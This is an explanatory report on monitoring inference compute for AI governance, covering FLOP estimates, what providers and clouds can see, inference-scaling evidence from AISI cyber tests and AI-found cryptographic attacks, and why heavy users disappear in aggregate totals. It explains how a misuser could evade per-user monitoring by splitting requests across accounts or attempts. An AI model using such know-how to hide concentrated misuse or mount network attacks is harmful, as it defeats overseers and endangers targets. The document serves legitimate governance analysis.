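# Monitoring inference compute for AI governance: totals, per-user thresholds and how to detect concentrated use

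## What is inference compute, and who can see it being used?

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained AI model. Every chatbot answer uses some of it, and so does every step taken by an AI agent, a model that works on a task through tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Training compute is the computing power used to produce the model. AI governance researchers are interested in inference compute because using more of it on a task can improve the same model's results. A customer with a large budget may therefore get results that ordinary customers do not get from the same model. Whether anyone notices depends on who measures compute use and what they measure.

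*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) divides a model's life into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, the developer refines it, for instance with feedback from people or other models. In deployment, customers use it through a chat window or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. All computation in deployment is inference, but some inference also happens in the earlier stages, because developers run existing models to write training data for new ones. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) counts that inference toward the new model's training compute, unless the data are publicly accessible. Under this rule, if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute used for all 100 counts.

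### Tokens and FLOP

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Engineers count computation in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb connects the two. A model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and to process a token the chip multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which is how *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, arrives at the factor. For P active parameters and T tokens:

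inference compute ≈ 2 × P × T FLOP

A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore uses about 2×10¹¹ FLOP per token, or about 2×10¹⁴ FLOP for 1,000 tokens (about 750 words). T includes both the prompt and the answer, and *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) applies the formula to the two combined.

Compute estimates should count only active parameters, because many recent models send each token through only a few of their internal sub-networks. The open model Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B has 80 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for any one token, so a compute estimate based on all 80 billion would be more than 25 times too high.

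Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. Both involve a forward pass, but training adds a backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust each parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. This is why the European Commission gives 6 × parameters × training tokens as the formula for the training compute of some large language models.

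The inference rule is an approximation that can give too low or too high a figure. For each new token, the model also processes the earlier text through an operation called attention, which takes more compute as that text gets longer. The GPT-3 paper left attention out because it typically came to less than 10% of the total for the models in question. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) instead makes FLOP per token depend on the combined length of prompt and response. An agent that has been working for hours has a long history to process, so the simple rule probably underestimates the kind of use that a regulator might care about. A plain count of tokens gives too high a figure when a provider uses caching, which means storing its intermediate results for a prompt and skipping most of the work when the same text comes in again. Neither error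 is likely to matter much when comparing users who differ by factors of a thousand, but either could matter near a threshold.

### Two ways to spend more on one task

Inference scaling means spending more inference compute on a task to get a better result. The user can make one attempt longer (sequential scaling) or make more attempts (parallel scaling).

*On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) defines sequential scaling in its simplest form, as lengthening a single chain of reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also includes methods in which the model criticises its first answer and then revises it. For agents, sequential scaling means more turns. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which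 the software intercepts an agent's attempt to stop and replaces it with an instruction to keep going.

Parallel scaling draws several candidate answers and keeps one, which can be chosen by majority vote, by a test that runs each candidate program, or by a model that judges the candidates. It can also run whole agents in parallel. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a budget of 100 agents per task, arranged as independent agents, as parallel teams of ten, and on some tasks as one team of 100.

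Reasoning for longer and making more attempts in parallel have different limits. A model can process a prompt in one pass, but it writes its answer one token at a time, and each token needs a pass that cannot start until the previous one ends. A chain of reasoning ten times as long therefore takes about ten times as long to finish. Ten parallel attempts take about as long as one if enough chips are available, so the limit on parallel attempts is mostly money.

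Yang and colleagues allow a model up to 131,072 tokens of reasoning and answer for a single attempt at a mathematics or programming problem, and up to 393,216 for an agent's attempt at a task. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 2.6×10¹⁶ FLOP to generate 131,072 tokens. A hundred agents running on this model, each generating the full 393,216 tokens, would produce about 39 million tokens and use nearly 8×10¹⁸ FLOP, about 40,000 times the compute of the 1,000-token exchange above. That total excludes the compute used to process what the agents read, which is often a lot of text.

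Users can concentrate inference compute on a single task. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times more compute on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy one. Scaling up pre-training does not allow this, because a larger model uses more compute on every task. A long chain of reasoning appears in the records as one unusually large request, while a hundred parallel attempts appear as a hundred requests, each of which may look ordinary. The user need not send them all from one account.

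### From the end user to the chip

Suppose an engineer asks a coding assistant to find a fault in a program. The company behind the assistant is an intermediary with no model of its own. It buys access from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI and passes the engineer's request along. The provider runs the model on a group of chips in a data centre, and it may rent those chips from a cloud provider. The answer returns by the same route, and each party sees a different part of the exchange.

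| Party | Content | Tokens | Account | Machine-hours and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End user | Own prompts and answers | Sometimes, for own use | Own | No |
| Intermediary | Its end users' requests | Yes | Its own end users | No |
| Provider | Yes, within its retention terms | Yes, for each customer | Its direct customers | Machine-hours; power only where it runs its own machines |
| Cloud provider that rents out machines | Normally no | No | The provider, as a tenant | Yes |
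| Meters on the chips and the building | No | No | No | Power |

The provider has the best view of tokens. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined four large services (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) and found that all of them record the input and output tokens for each request, with separate counts for cached text and hidden reasoning. They also tie requests to an authenticated account. Anthropic must hold at least as much detail about its customers as it shows them through its *Usage and Cost API*, which breaks down each customer's consumption by model, workspace and API key (the credential software presents with each request), in steps as short as one minute. The data usually appear within five minutes of the request.

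Content is less certain to remain available than token counts. Ansari notes that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and stores no content for some customers it approves. The provider must still keep token counts for those customers because it bills by them.

The provider may not know who the end user is. OpenAI or Anthropic receives the engineer's request from the coding-assistant company, together with the requests of everyone else who uses the assistant. An intermediary can help distinguish these users by attaching an identifier to each request. OpenAI recommends but does not require these identifiers. Its *Safety best practices* suggests a hash of the username or email address, which is a scrambled string that stays the same for each person without revealing who they are. Vercel relays requests to many models, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains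 that the customer supplies a string of at most 64 characters, which Vercel forwards to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta in whichever field that company uses. The identifier is meant to let the provider act against one abusive user without cutting off the whole intermediary. But the intermediary or its customer chooses the string, and a provider has no obvious way to tell whether two strings belong to one person.

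A cloud provider that only rents out machines sees much less of the request and more of the hardware. *Workload Intelligence* (Huang, Parayil and colleagues, 2024) describes customers' workloads as "essentially opaque" to the cloud platform, which typically receives only the type of virtual machine. Providers can still measure use from the outside, because they log machine type and hours of use for billing and track power draw and network traffic to maintain the equipment.

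One can estimate compute from such figures without seeing any tokens. The European Commission gives the formula for training, and the same arithmetic works for inference: number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation, where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation is the difficult factor because it depends on how many requests the provider processes together in a batch. In the cost model of *Inference economics of language models* (2025), the chip time per token is the larger of the time for the arithmetic and the time for reading the model's parameters out of memory. Batching spreads the reading over many requests. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, reads 3×10¹² bytes per second, and stores each parameter in one byte. The two times are then equal at a batch of about 170 requests. With a batch of ten, the chip spends most of its time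 waiting for memory and does about 6% of the arithmetic it could do. An hour on the same machine can therefore represent very different amounts of inference compute, and a cloud provider that knows only the hours can calculate little more than an upper limit.

Batching also prevents power meters from singling out a user, because the chip processes many people's requests at once and a meter measures their combined power draw. Data centres have these meters, but Ansari found no provider that offers energy metering for individual requests, and rates the idea "speculative" as a governance tool.

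Sometimes one company fills two of these roles. On Amazon Bedrock, the cloud provider AWS also runs models that other companies developed. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developers cannot access the accounts in which their models run, the logs, or customers' prompts and outputs. Anthropic therefore mostly cannot observe people who use Claude through Bedrock, though AWS can.

Who can read a heavy user's requests depends partly on contract terms, which can change quickly. When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, AWS told customers to switch on a setting that let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. By November, AWS's *Data retention* instead stated that AWS keeps the content of requests to the Fable 5 models for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review it, and shares none of it with Anthropic. For most OpenAI models on the same service, AWS retains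 only the traffic that an automatic filter has flagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

A user who downloads a model with openly available weights (the file of its parameters) and runs it on rented machines doesn't go through a model provider, so the only outside record is the cloud provider's count of machine-hours. If the user runs the model on their own hardware, there is no outside record.

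### Totals and thresholds

Existing legal thresholds are based on training compute. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and Ansari found that none of the threshold regimes in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom imposes an obligation on inference. The amount of compute customers later use to run a model therefore doesn't affect whether it crosses the threshold.

There are two basic ways to measure inference compute. Aggregate measurement adds up the use of many users, for example all the tokens that a provider serves in a month. Per-user measurement tracks each user separately, and a per-user threshold is the amount of use within a set period that triggers a report, a review or a limit. One heavy user may barely change the aggregate, just as one house drawing a hundred times the normal amount of electricity barely changes the reading for a whole town. Per-user measurement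 would show the excess, as a meter on that house would.

Let uᵢ be the inference compute of user i over the period. The aggregate is the sum of all the uᵢ. Applying a per-user threshold θ means comparing each uᵢ with θ separately. Whoever applies it has to choose θ, the length of the period and the meaning of "user", which depends on where in the chain the counting takes place. The coding-assistant company can count the engineer as a user, but the provider can count only the company unless it receives an identifier.

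## How much can heavy inference use add to what a model can do?

A per-user threshold is worthwhile only if users above it can get dangerous results that users below it can't. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, made the best-known argument that heavy use has this effect. Since then, other researchers have measured how performance changes with the number of tokens used, and a few projects have published what their results cost.

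### Ord's argument

Laws such as the EU's AI Act set thresholds on training compute, which work as a filter because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Ord argues that inference scaling weakens this link, since a user can run a model trained below the threshold with more compute. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs at the level of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so the first model was trained with a tenth of that amount and performs like one trained with a hundred times that amount.

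An earlier version of the essay, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb that roughly reproduces the example:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training compute + 0.7 × orders of inference compute

Using 10,000 times more inference adds four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The 0.7 reflects earlier findings that ten times more inference compute often helps about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Ord warns against relying on the formula too much, because the benefit depends on the task.

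No company could give every request 10,000 times the compute. Ord points out that if each task needs 100 times more inference, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks. But a user who needs extra compute for only a few tasks can increase it much further, and Ord suggests a factor of 100,000. If an ordinary task costs one cent, the same task would then cost $1,000. That is a lot for one answer, but a criminal group that needs only one could easily pay it. By the rule of thumb, increasing inference compute by five orders of magnitude is worth increasing training compute by 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

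Ord applies this to misuse. Someone who steals a model to run a business has to pay the high inference cost for every customer, while someone who wants help with a few tasks, such as getting access to chemical or biological weapons, pays it only a few times. Heavy inference therefore makes more models good enough for the second person's purpose.

The weak point in Ord's argument is that performance can plateau. He accepts that current techniques often reach a level that no amount of additional compute can raise, and that getting past it takes substantial research. He expects developers to keep pushing the plateau back, and cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But his argument depends on how far one model improves when its user gives it more compute, and a comparison between two different models can't show that.

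### What the exchange rate depends on

Much of the evidence for the rule of thumb comes from Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. They examined five techniques, and their estimates vary a lot with the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1–2 orders | About 1 order |
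| Tasks with sequential reasoning, or that split into easier parts | 2–3 orders | About 2 orders |
| Tasks with cheaply checked answers and room for many attempts | 5–6 orders | 3–4 orders |

The large numbers in the last row come from repeated sampling, a kind of parallel scaling. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

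1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer, and five thousand give 99%. The user then has to find the correct answer among the wrong ones. A computer can do this with very little compute for a program with automatic tests or a formal proof. Where checking takes a lot of work, the user can examine only a few candidates. Villalobos and Atkinson found that in such cases extra inference could replace at most about one order of magnitude of training compute, and that this took 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. They saw the largest trades only in coding problems and formal mathematics.

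Ord's factor of 100,000 is five orders of magnitude, so on these estimates, using that much more inference compute is worthwhile only for tasks whose answers are easy to check. On most other tasks, a user would waste most of the extra compute.

The study also predates reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning by default. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares an early reasoning model, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, with the model he assumes it was trained from. On hard mathematics problems, the score rose by 34 percentage points, and he attributes 28 of them to chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long. On two other benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain. An ordinary answer from a current model therefore includes inference scaling that would have counted as extra in 2023. A heavy user starts from a better baseline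 but may be able to increase inference compute by fewer orders of magnitude.

### A test on public benchmark data

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) tested Ord's argument on public data. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a ban would achieve little if inference could replace training without limit.

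The scores and token counts come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same benchmarks. The training-compute figures come from Epoch AI, and for most closed models they are estimates. Ruiloba Portilla used four benchmarks: graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), a mathematics competition (AIME 2025), expert questions from many academic subjects (Humanity's Last Exam) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band, then repeated this for models grouped by training compute and by release date.

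Returns diminish on all four. Additional tokens add less and less, and beyond some point the score levels off or falls. The pattern holds for every half-year of releases, although the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown. Models with more training compute also score higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful and that this part of Ord's argument is weaker than it looked. (A second part, about using inference to produce training data, holds up better in the analysis.)

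The reported exchange rate, which comes from the science questions, is 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one order of magnitude of training. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. The second count is about 14 times the first, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4. A gap of 1.4 orders would be a ratio of 25, and the models trained with less compute would have needed about 2.8 million tokens. Ruiloba Portilla doesn't explain the difference. It may be a slip, since 14 is 1.4 times ten.

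The correction doesn't change much. Both figures, 1.4 and 1.16, are within Epoch AI's range of one to two orders of magnitude for most language tasks. Ord's four orders of inference would replace 2.9 orders of training at 1.4 and 3.4 orders at 1.16, so his example works with either figure if the rate holds over all four orders. The flattening curves suggest that the rate doesn't hold that far on these benchmarks.

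Such data probably reveal little about one user who uses a lot of inference compute on one task. The token counts cover a whole benchmark run, so 1.6 million tokens for the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond is about 8,000 per question, an ordinary amount for a reasoning model. The curves also combine results from different models, which mixes the effect of more tokens with that of better training methods. And the analysis leaves out repeated sampling, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. Epoch AI found the largest tradeoffs between training and inference compute for that technique, and a user with a large budget and a task whose answers can be checked would probably try it.

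One comparison in the analysis does keep the model fixed while the effort changes. It uses gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took about nine times more compute to train. On a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On a test of customer-service agents, the smaller one gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks, which counts against the idea that running a small model for longer could make up for its size on the hardest problems.

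Falling prices may matter more than exchange rates. Ruiloba Portilla also tracked the cheapest model that reaches a given score on a broad index of benchmarks, and found that the cost of running the index fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The estimate is very uncertain. A weighted average gives a factor of 32,000, but excluding one score level that an expensive early reasoning model distorts lowers it to 27. If the median rate applied to hard research tasks, a project that costs $100,000 now would cost about $1,400 in a year, or about $3,700 at the lowest rate. These rates may not apply to such tasks, but a threshold in dollars would clearly need frequent revision.

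### Tests with very large token budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has more direct evidence on heavy use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, counting everything the model read and wrote. When a model's history grew too long for it to process, the software replaced the older parts with a summary so the model could continue. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of those runs, it was told after each answer whether the answer was correct.

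| Benchmark | Usual budget per task | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
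| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

On HealthBench, a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are weaker evidence about the effect of larger budgets, because evaluators already use large budgets there and the researchers less than doubled them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rose from a lower starting point of 1 million tokens to 10 million. The FrontierMath average comes from only 12 problems, and results varied widely between models.

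McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its submitted answers was correct, but a user without an answer key would have to choose one. When they scored only the first or last answer from the runs without feedback on correctness, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission doubled the score when the model got this feedback and raised it by about 40% when it didn't. This fits Epoch AI's finding that large amounts of inference are worth buying when answers are easy to check.

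Hacking attempts are easy to check, because an attack either works or fails. On a set of 71 short hacking exercises, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Some of Irregular's harder exercises cost nearly $100 per attempt.

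Irregular also proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget per attempt rises, cost per success first falls, because very short attempts rarely succeed, and then rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who wanted to save money would stop each attempt near the budget where cost per success is lowest and start a new one. Even a determined attacker's heavy use might therefore consist of many medium-sized attempts rather than one enormous one.

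AISI also expresses the results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's hacking exercises, *More compute, more capability* puts the horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, a sevenfold increase from using 20 times as many tokens. AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week's work. In one software test, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a program from scratch.

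*The Inference Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that a safety assessment at a fixed inference budget does not show what the same model can do when it reasons for longer. A heavy user may therefore be using abilities that the developer did not measure before release.

### From exercises to whole attacks

AISI's larger tests simulate an attack on an entire network. In "The Last Ones", the attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens, and was still making progress at that limit. AISI found that no model could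 finish with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Both simulated networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and the attacker started with access. The tests show that the model can take over small, poorly protected networks, but not whether it could take over a well-defended one.

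Better models can also make large inference budgets unnecessary. AISI's set of short exercises includes six that would take an expert eight hours or more. With only 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI had kept the limit that low to compare new models with old ones. The amount of inference that separates a dangerous user from an ordinary one can therefore fall as soon as a new model is released.

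*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI then spent two weeks using several models to look for flaws in a copy of its own research platform, set up like the real one but without real data. One model, starting with an ordinary researcher's access, found a way to reach other users' work by chaining five steps together. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The model used less than £150 worth of tokens, and the whole project less than £1,000. This is a single case, and AISI's staff guided some of the work, but it involved a real system and a flaw that nobody knew about.

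### Spending $100,000 on one problem

The best-documented case of concentrated spending is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer verify who sent a message. HAWK's designers had entered it in a US government competition for schemes that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how several Mythos Preview agents, working together with occasional advice from one researcher, found a faster attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. For the smallest version of HAWK, the estimated effort to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK in live systems.

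The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped with project management. The attack also needed no fundamentally new mathematics. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that it extends well-known tools, and treats this as the most worrying part. Spending on tokens may be able to replace a good deal of expertise when the remaining work is a long search through known methods.

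For a similar sum, Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic. Anthropic reports that this took one billion output tokens. The full cipher is unaffected. Two researchers needed nearly a month to check the result because the attack can't be run in practice. The HAWK attack can be run, so it was much easier to verify. The difficulty of checking did not prevent the AES discovery, but it shifted much of the work from the model to people.

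Neither case proves that $100,000 was necessary. Anthropic doesn't report a run with a smaller budget, and other work from the same summer was far cheaper. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions or major progress on ten long-standing problems, one of them related to the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography. OpenAI says the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) reads the $2,000 as the cost per problem, and notes that OpenAI doesn't say how many problems it spent such sums on without success. Even on Willison's reading, one solution cost a fiftieth as much as the HAWK attack. The models and problems were different, so the comparison shows only that the cost of a result is a poor guide to its importance.

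For its October release, OpenAI tried far more problems, giving an unreleased model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most got a single prompt, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). This produced 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much compute as three hours of using ChatGPT Pro, its premium subscription, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

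If the unsuccessful problems took as long as the successful ones, the project used the equivalent of about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro. Measuring compute per user would flag the project as a very heavy user, but a limit on compute per problem would not flag any of its work. Both measures would flag the HAWK project.

### Which amounts are dangerous, and are they unusual?

For attacks on computer networks, the dangerous amounts of inference are modest. AISI's simulated takeover needed between 30 million and 100 million tokens, and the attack path in its own cloud cost less than £150. A hundred million tokens is 100,000 times a chat exchange of 1,000 tokens, so one agent can now reach Ord's extreme factor in a single long run. That many tokens is also about six times the budget that published evaluations allow for one software-engineering task on SWE-Bench Pro. A programmer who leaves coding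 agents running could plausibly use as much within days for harmless work.

The cryptographic attacks are more unusual. A billion output tokens and $100,000 in about a week would stand out on an individual's or small team's account, though less so on a large company's. Yet a model with 100 billion active parameters would use only 2×10²⁰ FLOP to generate a billion tokens, one fifty-thousandth of the EU's training threshold. An inference threshold would have to be several orders of magnitude lower to cover such use.

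The evidence is weakest for biological and chemical weapons, the misuse that Ord mentions, because none of these tests measured how a model's help with them changes with the token budget. AISI expects smaller gains where feedback is absent, slow or unreliable, and a laboratory experiment gives much slower feedback than a computer program. Heavy inference use may therefore add less to work on these weapons than to hacking, but that is only a guess until someone tests it.

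## Why can one very heavy user disappear in the total?

Suppose a provider serves 10¹⁵ tokens in a month to a billion users, and one of those users consumes 10¹⁰. These are round numbers of about the right size for a large provider today. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the heavy user's bill is $100,000, about what each of Anthropic's two cryptographic attacks cost. Real prices vary. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, lists $2 per million input tokens for one model and $50 per million output tokens for another, so 10¹⁰ tokens could cost from $20,000 to $500,000 before discounts.

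The average user consumes one million tokens (10¹⁵ tokens ÷ 10⁹ users). The heavy user consumes 10,000 times as much, or 10¹⁰ tokens, but that is still only 0.001% of the total. If the total normally changes by 5% from one month to the next (also an assumption), it moves by 5×10¹³ tokens, which is 5,000 times the heavy user's consumption. Nobody could find this user by looking at the total, even though 10¹⁰ tokens would cover a hundred attempts at AISI's simulated network takeover, at 100 million tokens each.

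In general, a user who consumes r times the average among N users has a share of r/N. If the total usually swings by a fraction s, then

user's consumption ÷ usual swing = r ÷ (s × N)

With r = 10,000, s = 0.05 and N = 10⁹, this comes to 1/5,000. To match the swing, a user would have to consume 50 million times the average, which would cost $500 million a month. The number of users matters as much as the heavy user's consumption. At a provider with only 100,000 users and the same average, the same person would account for about 10% of the total and would be easy to notice.

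Ord's scenario, in which a few tasks get far more compute than usual, works the same way. If a fraction f of tasks gets m times the ordinary amount, the total grows by a factor of 1 + f × (m − 1). With Ord's m of 100,000, scaling up one task in two million adds 5% to the total, but scaling up one in ten billion adds 0.001%. The heavy user fits the second case because, if an ordinary task takes 1,000 tokens, the provider handles about a trillion tasks a month, and the user's hundred attempts are one in ten billion of those tasks.

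Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. If the monthly swings were independent of each other, the error in an average over n months would be 5% divided by the square root of n. That error would take 25 million months to shrink to the size of the heavy user's share.

### Growth, daily cycles and new models

A steady 5% swing is a generous assumption, because real totals move much more. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that traffic through Google's API rose 40% in three months (about 12% a month), to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. In the example, 12% growth would add 1.2×10¹⁴ tokens, or 12,000 times the heavy user's consumption. On Google's actual traffic, the heavy user would add about 230,000 tokens a minute if they spread their use evenly over the month, an increase that ordinary growth produces every three and a half minutes.

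The growth is too unpredictable for an analyst to subtract. According to Sacra, Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by 47% from the second to the third. At the earlier rate, third-quarter revenue would have been about $28 billion, but it was $17 billion. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of token use because prices change. Anthropic estimated that price reductions alone lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

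Measuring over shorter periods makes a burst of use more visible, but the normal daily variation in traffic would still hide it. If the heavy user consumed all 10¹⁰ tokens in 60 hours, the time that the HAWK attack took, they would account for 0.012% of the traffic in those hours, compared with 0.001% over the month. If they consumed them all in a single hour, their share would be 0.7%. The provider in the example serves about 1.4×10¹² tokens in an average hour. If the busiest hour of the day has twice the traffic of the quietest, the gap between them is more than 90 times what the heavy user consumes in the whole month.

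New models make past totals a poor guide to normal use. Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, and by 4 December it had processed 100 trillion tokens for customers, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). That is 10,000 times the heavy user's monthly consumption, from one model in 16 days. Some of this use probably moved from older models, so it isn't all growth, but separate totals for each model would still show a sudden rise for the new one and perhaps a fall for the others. Such launches are frequent. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old. A provider that compared each model's total with that model's past totals would therefore rarely have more than a few months of history.

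### What totals are public?

Google's API processes 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 1.4×10¹⁵ in 30 days, which is more than the provider in the example. Google also reports more than a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, but dividing the tokens by the users would not give the average use per person, because the token figure covers the API rather than the app.

China publishes a national figure for token use. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said in August 2025 that daily use had risen from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to over 30 trillion by mid-2025 (TechNode, *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand*, 2025). An official survey put the total for 2025 at 21.1 quadrillion tokens, or 2.11×10¹⁶ (CnTechPost, *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth*, 2026). In that survey, daily use rose from just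 over 1 trillion tokens at the start of the year to 100 trillion at the end. By March 2026, daily use had passed 140 trillion.

These figures don't fit together well. If daily use had risen in a straight line from 1 trillion tokens in January to 30 trillion in June and then to 100 trillion in December, the year's total would have been about 15 quadrillion. Exponential growth between the same points would give a lower total. The official total is about 6 quadrillion higher than the straight-line estimate. Perhaps use jumped early in each half of the year, or perhaps the annual survey included traffic that the daily figures didn't. The unexplained difference is about 600,000 times what the heavy user consumes in a month.

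Later figures are even harder to reconcile. In August 2026, 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, a Securities Times news item that relied on the state broadcaster CCTV, put China's use in June at more than 500 trillion tokens a day. It named no government agency as its source. To reach that level, use would have had to grow by about 50% a month from March to June, after growing by about 40% in the whole first quarter. In November, 央广网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026), which covered a press conference at China's World Internet Conference, still gave the March figure of 140 trillion.

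It is also unclear what the national figure covers. According to industry data reported by CGTN (2026), China's international broadcaster, ByteDance's Doubao alone exceeded 120 trillion tokens a day in March. If both counts covered the same kind of traffic, this one company would account for about 86% of the country's use. That is possible, but the two counts may well cover different traffic.

| Published total | Tokens | 10¹⁰ tokens as a share of it |
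|---|---|---|
| Google's API, October 2026, over 30 days | 1.4×10¹⁵ | 0.0007% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, first 16 days | 10¹⁴ | 0.01% |
| China at the March 2026 rate, over 30 days | 4.2×10¹⁵ | 0.0002% |
| China at the reported June 2026 rate, over 30 days | 1.5×10¹⁶ | 0.00007% |

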